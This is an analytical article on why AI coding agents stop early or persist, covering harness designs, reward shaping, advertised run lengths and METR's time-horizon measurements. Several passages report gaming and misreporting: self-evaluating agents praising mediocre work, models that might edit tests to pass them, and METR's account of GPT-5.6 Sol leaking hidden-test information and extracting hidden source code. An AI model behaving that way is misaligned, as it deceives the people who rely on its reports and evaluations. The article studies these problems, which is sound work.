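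When an agent stops early by declaring the job done, the cause may be missing information rather than a reluctance to continue. A folder that contains a working chat page can look like a finished project if there is no record of the features still to be built. Anthropic therefore has the first session prepare the project for later ones by writing a set-up script, a file where agents log their progress, and a first entry in git, the version-control system that records changes to the code.

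The first session also expands the user's request into a list of features. For a copy of Anthropic's claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, each with a description, steps for checking it, and a field that initially marks the feature as failing. Later sessions can therefore see which features still don't work, even when many already do. They read the progress file and the git history, make incremental progress, and leave the code in a clean state with a note of what they did.

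Starting afresh has another advantage over compaction, which continues the same session from a summary. In a post on managing context, Anthropic reports that all models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows, though to varying degrees. Some models also begin wrapping up their work as they approach what they take to be their context limit, which an Anthropic engineer calls "context anxiety" in a later post on harness design. Like "laziness", the term describes behaviour and is not evidence of a feeling.

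Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such a strong tendency to wrap up early that compaction alone was not enough. The engineer's team instead cleared the context window entirely and started a new agent with a written handover. This stopped the problem, but runs became slower and more complicated, used more tokens, and depended on the handover containing everything the next agent needed.

Opus 4.5 mostly did not need the resets. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the behaviour was gone when Opus 4.5 ran in the same harness, and the resets had become "dead weight". The Anthropic engineer says more cautiously that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed the behaviour, and then ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction.

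The harness stayed the same, so this is useful evidence that the model itself can affect when an agent stops. But the two models belong to different product lines and differ in many ways, and the evidence is engineers' observations rather than measured rates. Opus 4.5 could also lose one form of early stopping and keep another, since it still needed help to recognize that a half-built application was unfinished.

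### Checkers and loops

Even a model with a full list of requirements may misjudge whether it has met them. The Anthropic engineer found that agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was obviously mediocre to a human. The engineer had one agent write the code and another evaluate it by clicking through the running application as a user would. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on what would count as done. One stage had 27 criteria for a single part of the program. If the work fell below the threshold on any of the evaluator's broader grades, the stage failed and the coding agent received detailed feedback.

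The engineer compared this harness with a single agent on a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to input. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. Its planner agent had expanded the sentence into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI-assisted level designer that the user had not asked for. The full harness therefore ran longer partly because its task was larger, and the comparison does not show how much the evaluator contributed.

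The evaluator was lenient too. Early versions found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant, and approved the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made its grading reasonable, though it still missed bugs in less obvious parts of the program. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones.

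More rounds did not always give a better result. In a related experiment on website design, the engineer ran 5 to 15 rounds of criticism and revision, for up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. But stopping as soon as the page was acceptable would have missed what the engineer considered a creative leap on a site for a fictional Dutch art museum, when the tenth round replaced a polished page with a three-dimensional gallery.

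Customers can build a simpler version of this arrangement with stop hooks. These can be scripts that run a fixed check, but Anthropic also describes two kinds that use a model. A prompt-based hook sends a Claude model a question, such as whether all the requested tasks are complete, and passes the reason back to Claude if the answer is no. An experimental agent-based hook can also inspect files and run commands.

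Prompt-based hooks and /goal both let the run end if the checking model judges a condition impossible to meet. OpenAI's benchmark prompt for GPT-4.1 has no such provision. Anthropic also advises users to include constraints in a goal, such as that no other test file may change, because a model told only to make the tests pass might alter the tests.

The harness keeps a goal active through interruptions that the model didn't cause. Claude Code restores the goal when a user resumes a closed session, and it retries up to three times when the server is overloaded. Claude Code could originally start any number of turns on its own to check on background work, but Anthropic now allows three such turns per goal before the user has to send another message.

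Some users had built a cruder loop themselves, which they call the Ralph Wiggum loop after the character in *The Simpsons*. DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* traces it to a five-line script by Geoffrey Huntley that sends Claude a prompt, checks whether the output passes a test, and sends the prompt again if it does not. Claude's file changes stay on disk, so each attempt starts from the files the last one left.

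Anthropic released its own version as a plugin in December 2025, according to DreamHost. The plugin uses a stop hook to resend the same prompt until Claude outputs an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or the run reaches a maximum number of rounds, according to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page. Unlike Huntley's script, the plugin therefore lets the working model end the run by producing the phrase, whether or not a test has passed.

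| Method | What decides that the work is done | Other ways the run can end |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence prompt | The working model | Step or spending limit, user interruption |
| Script as stop hook | A fixed check, such as a test command | Cap on consecutive blocks, user interruption |
| /goal | A second model that reads the conversation | "Impossible" verdict, clause limiting turns, lack of progress |
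| Huntley's script | A test | User interruption |
| Ralph Loop plugin | A phrase from the working model | Maximum number of rounds |

How reliable a loop's results are depends on the check that ends it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a 20% chance of producing correct work, and that the check accepts all correct work but also one in ten wrong results. A single attempt then has a 20% chance of ending in accepted correct work and an 8% chance of ending in accepted wrong work. If the attempts are independent, a loop of up to ten raises the chance of accepted correct work to about 69% and of accepted wrong work to about 28%. The user gets many more finished jobs, but two in seven of them are still wrong.

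Real attempts are not independent, because each one starts from the files the previous one left. Claude may build on earlier progress, or it may spend ten rounds extending a bad design.

Osmani's *Practical Loop Engineering* quotes an example /goal condition that asks Claude to bring a homepage's score on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages out of 100, to at least 90 and to stop after five tries. The harness keeps the agent working after a failed attempt, but lets it settle for a score below 100 and stop after the fifth try.

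### Reinforcement learning on graded tasks

Training can make a model less likely to stop, even without a special prompt or harness. Developers commonly train coding agents with reinforcement learning, in which they reward successful attempts at a task and adjust the model to make similar behaviour more likely. For example, a developer might start with a program that contains a bug and a set of tests that will pass once the bug is fixed. The model makes many different attempts to fix the bug, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.

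In the simplest form of the method, the adjustment to the model's weights after an attempt is proportional to

(*R* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

Here *R* is the attempt's reward, *b* is the average reward, *a*ₜ is the token the model produced at point *t*, *s*ₜ is everything in its context at that point, and π is the probability it gave that token. ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make the token more likely. Training makes all the tokens in an above-average attempt more likely in similar circumstances, and those in a below-average attempt less likely. The marker that ends a reply is one of those tokens, so the method also trains the model on when to stop.

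Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times and its first fix fails the tests every time. In 40 attempts it reports what it has done and stops, which gets a reward of 0. In the other 60 it reads the error message and tries again, and 30 of these succeed, each getting a reward of 1. The average reward across all 100 attempts is 0.3. The attempts that stopped are 0.3 below that average, while those that continued average 0.5, which is 0.2 above it. Training will therefore make the model more likely to read the error and continue after a failed test, without the developer having to reward persistence itself.

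Rewarding a model only for passing tests gives it little reason to stop at the right time. If it fixes the bug at step 20 and polishes the code for another 180 steps, it earns the same reward as if it had stopped, provided the polishing breaks nothing. The model also learns nothing about giving up from an impossible task. Every attempt earns 0, which is also the average, so training doesn't adjust the model, whether it stopped after five steps or 500.

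A developer can change this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each step. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the attempt that stops at step 20 receives a reward of 0.98 and the one that continues to step 200 receives 0.80. Another 50 steps lower the reward by 0.05, so they are worth taking only if they raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. A model trained this way learns to abandon some tasks that it could eventually have solved. A smaller penalty makes it try for longer, while a larger one can make it stop early again.

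A fixed step limit has a different effect. If an attempt ends at step 100 and the tests run on whatever code exists by then, the model benefits from having working code before the limit but gets no practice in continuing past it. This kind of training could produce a habit of wrapping up near the end of the context window, like the one Anthropic saw in Sonnet 4.5. However, Anthropic does not give a cause in *Scaling Managed Agents*, and other explanations are possible.

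### Compaction as a trained skill

Harnesses can compact a session with any model, but OpenAI calls GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max its first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction. The company says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task.

OpenAI did not describe the training procedure in its announcement. It says that it trained the model on tasks such as preparing code changes for review, reviewing code and building web pages, but not how it graded them, how long the attempts could last, or whether it penalized length. One natural approach would be to let an attempt continue through compaction and run the tests only at the end, though OpenAI may have used another. If the model writes the summaries, their tokens would then share in the reward, and leaving out an unresolved error would tend to lower it. The model would learn both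 what to record and how to continue from an incomplete record.

The published results do not isolate the effect either. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max solved 77.9% of tasks and its predecessor, GPT‑5.1‑Codex, solved 73.7%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line, they scored 58.1% and 52.8%. OpenAI ran the new model at "extra high" reasoning effort and the old one at "high", and enabled compaction in all the runs. The gains could come from more thinking, better general training or better use of compaction. OpenAI also does not say how many runs were long enough to need compaction.

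OpenAI says the model will keep revising its work and fixing failed tests until it "ultimately" delivers a successful result. This is how the company wants customers to understand the model's persistence, and it gives no success rate for long tasks alongside the claim. The same announcement says that, at medium effort, the model did better than its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified while using 30% fewer thinking tokens. OpenAI was thus selling an agent that could work for longer while thinking less. Experience with GPT-5.1 a few days earlier had shown that saving tokens can leave work unfinished.

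### Did the 2023 complaints lead to persistence training?

Users who complained about GPT-4 Turbo and developers who wrote persistence prompts objected to similar behaviour, with models doing part of a job and handing back the rest. This does not show that the complaints led to the prompts or to later training. OpenAI's documented response to the complaints is the January 2024 update.

OpenAI and Anthropic give more immediate reasons for their later work on persistence. OpenAI says the GPT-4.1 reminders turn a model in a "chatbot-like state" into a more autonomous agent, and supports this with a benchmark score. Anthropic says that developers increasingly ask agents to take on work that spans hours or days. Cursor wanted fewer interruptions during long tasks, so it changed the prompt in its product. This is clear evidence of a customer influencing how a model behaves, but OpenAI does not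 say that it retrained GPT-5 in response.

Developers would have had a reason to keep models from stopping early even if nobody had complained in 2023. A chatbot that leaves a table half filled may still satisfy a user who wanted an example, but a coding agent that stops before the tests pass fails the task. Any developer that trains on such tasks, or competes on benchmarks made of them, will favour models that continue after an error.

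The sequence of models also fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI had worked steadily on the problem since the complaints. Almost two years after promising a fix for lazy GPT-4, it was telling customers to prompt GPT-5.1 for completeness because the model sometimes stopped too soon. OpenAI could still have learned from the complaints and then lost some of the improvement while making a model cheaper to run. Deciding between these accounts would require knowing which training examples or rewards OpenAI changed after the complaints. Its announcement of GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max doesn't give that information or mention the complaints.

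## Advertised runs of hours and days, and what they measure

Anthropic and OpenAI released four models between May and November 2025 and promoted them partly by how long each had kept working. Anthropic gave 7 hours for Claude Opus 4 in *Introducing Claude 4* and more than 30 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. OpenAI gave more than 7 hours for GPT‑5‑Codex in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) and, two months later, more than 24 hours for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. In *Working at the frontier* (2026), Anthropic promoted Claude Fable 5 with a customer's account of agents that worked through the night.

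### What the developers disclosed

To know what to expect from such a run, a buyer would need the task, the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the cost and some check on the result. Anthropic and OpenAI left out most of this.

| | Claude Opus 4 | GPT‑5‑Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025 | November 2025 | 2026 |
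| Advertised run | 7 hours | more than 7 hours | more than 30 hours | more than 24 hours | overnight |
| Task | new feature for vLLM, an open-source library | "large, complex tasks" | "complex, multi-step tasks" | not named | not named |
| Number of runs | 1 | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Observer | engineer at Rakuten | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI | manager at Rakuten |
| Human help | "occasional guidance" | none, according to OpenAI | not stated | not stated | none while the manager slept |
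| Harness | Claude Code | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Cost | not given | not given | not given | not given | not given |
| Check on the result | comparison with a reference method | not described | not described | not described | the model's own checks, then human sign-off |

Only the Opus 4 claim comes with a named task and a named engineer. In its announcement, Anthropic credits Rakuten, a Japanese e-commerce company, with a "demanding open-source refactor running independently for 7 hours". According to Anthropic's case study for prospective customers, *Rakuten accelerates development with Claude Code*, Rakuten machine learning engineer Kenta Naruse asked Claude Code to add a method for extracting activation vectors to vLLM, a library for running language models. Activation vectors are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The library has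 12.5 million lines of code in several programming languages. Claude Code finished the job in a single run, and the new code's output matched that of a reference method with 99.9% numerical accuracy.

Naruse wrote no code during the seven hours, but he "provided occasional guidance". Run length counts only time without human input, so each piece of guidance starts a new run. The longest stretch that Claude worked alone could have been much shorter than seven hours, and "running independently" overstates what happened. Fortune (2025) also quotes a Rakuten manager who put the total at "nearly seven hours".

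The accuracy figure shows that someone compared the result with a known answer, but it covers only the numbers the code produces. Anthropic does not report whether vLLM's maintainers accepted the code or how many attempts Naruse made. Even if he made only one, a single success is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeds at such a job only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt.

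OpenAI observed GPT‑5‑Codex working for more than 7 hours at a time "during testing". It reports that the model fixed failing tests and delivered a successful implementation, but does not name the tasks. The same post includes an example from OpenAI's refactoring benchmark, a change to 232 files of Gitea, an open-source program for hosting code. OpenAI does not connect this example to the 7-hour runs.

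OpenAI's figures on its own employees' use of Codex are more informative about persistence. In the 10% of turns with the fewest generated tokens, GPT‑5‑Codex used 93.7% fewer tokens than GPT-5. In the 10% with the most, it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing code, and revising its work. A model that had only become less likely to stop would have produced longer turns throughout, so these figures suggest GPT‑5‑Codex was better at matching its effort to the task. OpenAI does not say how many turns it compared, whether employees gave the two models similar work, or how many hours the longest turns took.

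For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's evidence is one sentence reporting that it observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours". Anthropic does not say whether the model finished the tasks. The phrase could describe an agent that worked alone for 30 hours, or a project of that length in which engineers answered questions. One customer quoted in the announcement mentions "30+ hours of autonomous coding" but does not describe a particular job.

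The model may have depended heavily on the harness to keep working for those 30 hours. Anthropic released the model with a memory tool and a context-editing feature, which it said would let agents run longer. A 30-hour job would probably fill several context windows, so Anthropic's longest runs may also have relied on the fresh sessions and written handovers that its engineers used to keep Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early.

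OpenAI attributes the 24-hour figure for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to "internal evaluations". Its announcement includes a video of the model reorganizing the code of Codex CLI, but OpenAI trimmed and sped up the recording, so viewers cannot tell how long the session took. OpenAI does not say that the video shows one of the 24-hour runs. It tells developers that reviewing the agent's work becomes more important as its tasks get longer, and this review takes time beyond the 24 hours.

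Yusuke Kaji, who manages Rakuten's use of AI, says that with models earlier than Fable 5, a wrong assumption at the start could waste a job meant to run for five hours or a full day unless a person caught it. He says Fable 5 checks its own work more often and notices its mistakes before he would have to point them out at two or three in the morning. His team measures the share of tasks completed and the cost per task, but Anthropic does not publish either figure. Kaji gives Fable 5 only the work where its extra ability changes the outcome and leaves the rest to smaller models. He is therefore paying for a model that corrects its own errors during long runs, which is a narrower requirement than being able to run for a long time.

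Advertised hours are even harder to interpret when many agents run at once. At the time of the Rakuten case study, Naruse was building a system to split an update of the company's codebase, a job that would normally take more than a month by hand, among 24 parallel Claude Code sessions. If 24 sessions each work for one hour, a developer could truthfully advertise either one hour of clock time or 24 hours of agent work.

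### Success rates and costs

None of the five claims includes a success rate or a price, and neither can be worked out from the hours. Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step sends the model 100,000 tokens and returns 1,000, at a cost of about 32 cents. A 30-hour run would then cost about $570 at one step a minute, or $19 at one step every half hour. Discounts for repeated text would change both figures, but two runs of equal length could still differ greatly in price.

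The price of a usable result also depends on how often runs fail. At $570 a run, each success costs about $630 if nine runs in ten produce working code. If one in four does, each success costs about $2,280, and an engineer has to spend time finding out which run succeeded.

### How the press ranked the models

News coverage used the advertised hours to compare models. Axios, in *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own*, called Sonnet 4.5's figure "a big step up from the seven hours" of Opus 4. The 30 hours came from an undescribed observation at Anthropic, which had not said that the model worked alone. The seven hours came from a partly supervised job at a customer, Rakuten, whose engineer guided the model.

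VentureBeat put Opus 4's 7 hours in its headline and suggested that tasks which had needed continuous human attention could now go to systems that stay focused for hours or even days. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5-Codex model to automate time-consuming coding tasks* (2025) was more careful, attributing the 7-hour figure for GPT-5-Codex to OpenAI and quoting the words "during testing".

According to AllMind's *Startup Anthropic says its new AI model can code for hours*, a summary of a news report, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 45 minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for Opus 4. Anthropic's researchers had also run Opus 4 for 24 hours on a Pokémon game. A long game nearly always offers another move, so the 24-hour run is evidence that the agent kept playing, but not that it could finish a piece of software that took as long.

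Taken at face value, Anthropic's advertised run times rose 40-fold in seven months, from 45 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 30 hours for Sonnet 4.5 in September. But Axios reports that Anthropic described the complexity of tasks its new models could handle as doubling every six months. At that rate, complexity would have risen a little more than twofold over the same period.

### METR's time horizon

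METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task AI agents can complete, and it is easy to confuse with run length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a given rate, such as half the time for the 50% horizon.

To estimate it, METR hires people with experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and times them on a set of tasks. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, within a limit on time and tokens, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the formula is

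*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

In a November 2025 evaluation of GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, METR found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.82, for which the formula gives the model about a 31% chance of completing a task that takes a human 7 hours and about a 14% chance of completing one that takes 24 hours. These are rough extrapolations, since METR had few tasks of that length.

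The formula counts 24 hours of human work, whereas OpenAI's announcement refers to 24 hours of clock time for the model. METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. An agent that finishes a two-hour task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes three hours, provided both stay within the limits. The time horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the work an agent can do, and persistence affects it only when continuing leads to a correct result.

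The 50% describes tasks of that length as a group, and an agent's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Starting over after a failure would help with the tasks where results varied, but probably not with those where every attempt failed.

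METR also bases its task lengths on people who are new to the project. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the codebase would be faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and most have an automatic check. In a researcher's note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

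### Advertised hours beside METR's figures

METR (2026) published a revised table of horizons in January, with results from two versions of the test. The original, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), had 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) has 228 and runs on different software. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Advertised run | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
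| Claude Opus 4 | 7 hours | 86 minutes (44–144) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| GPT‑5‑Codex | more than 7 hours | not listed | not listed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 30 hours | 122 minutes (59–252) | not listed |
| GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max | more than 24 hours | 173 minutes (81–411) | not listed |

GPT-5, on which OpenAI based GPT‑5‑Codex, scored 138 minutes on TH1 and 214 on TH1.1. Sonnet 4.5 scored 164 minutes on the TH1 tasks when METR ran them on the new software, compared with 122 on the old. In February METR added a TH1.1 result for GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max to its online chart. The table's figures all predate a March correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

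Sonnet 4.5 has the longest advertised run, but its horizon on TH1 is shorter than GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max's. Horizons on TH1 also rose far less than advertised hours, which increased 40-fold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56 minutes on TH1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 122, a little more than double, which is roughly the pace Anthropic had described.

METR's ranking is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap heavily. In a note, its researcher warns that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could have improved its score, even inadvertently, by training on similar work.

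An agent with a horizon of under three hours could still complete a genuine 24-hour run. METR uses tasks that cannot easily be split into independent pieces, and it notes that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Many large refactoring jobs are similarly repetitive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent must make separate edits to 232 files and has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of getting them all right on the first try is about one in 40 billion. If tests catch every mistake and the agent can make up to three independent attempts at each file, that chance rises to about 79%. Such a job could take many hours even if no step would be difficult for a person.

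Persistence would matter a great deal in that example, because an agent that stopped at the first failed test would almost never finish. Other long runs may accomplish less because the agent repeated the same mistake or kept revising code that already worked. OpenAI says that in its 24-hour runs the agent fixed failed tests and ended with a successful result. This suggests repeated correction, but the description includes no record of the runs that an outsider could check.

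METR's evaluation of GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max provides some evidence on whether more work led to more success. METR gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then. The model generally used the tokens productively, but the benefit was modest beyond 5 million. Some models' scores also rose just before their budgets ran out, because METR's harness reminded them to submit their solutions. At least some of those agents evidently had a passing solution, or were close to one, but had not submitted it.

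METR also tried OpenAI's Codex harness and a simple harness with automatic compaction. Both appeared to do worse than METR's harness, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below an hour. METR could not run the three harnesses on exactly the same tasks, and it suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a harness built for long sessions produces more correct solutions.

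### Models that exceed the test

In 2026 the leading models reached the limits of METR's tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks that would take a human 8 hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them, and the other 26 times are estimates. METR (2026) examined the consequences in March using Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. It estimated the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, but the set had no task longer than 30 hours and few tasks near the top of its range to determine where the curve should lie.

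METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most of the drop came from a few tasks in which the agent must optimize machine learning software. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the model's high scores to its particular strength at optimization. These tasks reward an agent for continuing to improve a result, but METR did not test whether persistence explained the high scores.

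The fitted curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task that takes a human less than 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more success on very long tasks.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions another of the curve's assumptions, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks with a more flexible method. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily outside that range. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.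 The models with advertised runs in 2025 all had horizons above 30 minutes, so this flat stretch does not explain the differences between them.

On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It gave the model's horizon as at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's (2026) tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June raised a further difficulty, because the measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted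 hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* translates 270 hours into nearly seven weeks of full-time human work, which is at least nine times as long as any task in the test. The lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview. The middle figure is so uncertain because discarding the cheating attempts left no results for several of the most informative long tasks. For GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max, by contrast, counting cheating as success raised the estimate only from 2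 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

Cheating could distort advertised runs in the same way. An agent that keeps working until the tests pass has more time to find a way around them, and a developer that counts passing tests will record a success. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such cases. OpenAI does not mention a comparable check in its accounts of the 7-hour and 24-hour runs. METR's results are not fully independent of OpenAI, which had the right to review both evaluation reports before publication. METR says the review of its GPT-5.6 Sol report did not change its conclusions.

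Some press coverage had become more careful by then. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) noted that a time horizon does not measure continuous runtime. But in November, MIT Technology Review was still describing METR's chart as often misinterpreted.

That month Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next set of evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes the MIT Technology Review article, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding. AI models designed evaluations for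 METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results limit what long coding runs can show about other work. A coding agent can run the tests after each change to check its progress. An agent asked to design a useful evaluation has no such check, so it could work for 30 hours without getting closer to a good one.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's horizons also overstate what agents can do in real software and research work. He cites data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than benchmark tasks. He says the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says has published less detailed figures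 than OpenAI. METR's researcher had already written in January that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

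## Experiments on when agents stop

METR's tests suggest that extra work sometimes adds little, but METR did not set out to measure persistence. Other researchers have measured it more directly. Some gave the same tasks to agents with different training or harnesses, and others checked an agent's work after every step to find when it first became correct. Both training and harnesses affected how long an agent persisted, and the more persistent agent did not always solve more tasks.

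### Agents that could not end early

*PaperBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. It breaks the papers down into 8,316 requirements, and a language model judges which of them an agent's work meets. Each agent had up to 12 hours.

In the main experiment, the harness ran until the model chose to finish or time ran out. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming that it had replicated the whole paper or had met a problem it could not solve. The researchers then built a second harness that removed the option of finishing early and prompted the model to work piece by piece, and they tested it on three models.

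| Model | Version | Score when it could finish early | Score when it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The two models that had often stopped early improved substantially, which suggests that stopping early had made their scores much lower. Sonnet, which had not had this problem, did worse. However, the second harness also changed the prompts, so the table does not show how much of the effect came from removing the option to finish. The researchers suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better and that Sonnet might have beaten o1 with the old prompts and no option to finish, but they did not test this.

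More time helped much less than removing the option to finish. Letting o1 run for 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%. On four papers, the researchers also compared o1 with people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. o1 was ahead at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour because it could not find ways to improve what it had written, even though the harness kept it working. The people overtook it after 24 hours.

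All three models predate the persistence reminders that OpenAI published for GPT-4.1 and the advertised runs of 7 hours or more. The experiment is good evidence that early stopping limited agents at the start of 2025, but weak evidence about current agents.

### Training on longer examples

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, changed the model and kept the harness the same. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and about 59,000 runs in which a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, completed a command-line task. They trained Qwen3-8B by imitation, making it more likely to produce whatever the stronger model had done next.

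Dang and colleagues trained four versions on the same runs but cut the runs off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, depending on the version. They then gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench and repeated this evaluation four times.

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
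| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved in all eight attempts | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Successful attempts that had met an error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |

Longer examples helped up to 12K. From 12K to 16K, the number of successes didn't change beyond the margin of error, while training took 43% longer. The average length of successful runs grew from 10.8 steps to 12.7, and from 12.6 to 15.1 for successful runs that had hit an error.

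Dang and colleagues divide the change into three stages. At 4K they find under-persistence, where the model stops before recovering from an error. In one task, fixing a web scraper, the 4K model noticed that the output was faulty but dismissed the problem as acceptable. At 12K they find productive persistence, where the model diagnoses an error and fixes it. At 16K they find over-persistence, where the model continues to act when further work is unnecessary or harmful. In some 16K runs on the web scraper, the model produced a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and broke the program while trying to fix the flaw.

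The evidence for these labels is indirect. A script identified runs that recovered from an error by searching the terminal output for phrases such as "command not found", which shows that an error message appeared but not whether the agent responded to it well. By this measure, the share of successes that involved an error was highest at 4K (78%) and lower at 12K (74%). When the researchers classified successful runs on 36 tasks by hand, the share rose from 39% at 4K to 44% at 16K. The two methods therefore give conflicting evidence on whether longer examples made recovery a larger part of the model's success.

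Run length is also an imperfect measure of persistence. Successful runs were shortest at 12K, shorter even than those of the supposedly under-persistent 4K model. On one task involving the text editor Vim, which Dang and colleagues use as an example of over-persistence, the 16K model averaged 23 steps and the 4K model 28. The average at 16K may also have risen because the model began to succeed at tasks that need long runs, such as finding the way through a maze. Between 12K and 16K, results improved on 11 tasks and got worse on 13. On one task that improved, repairing a failed build, successes rose from three in eight to seven in eight.

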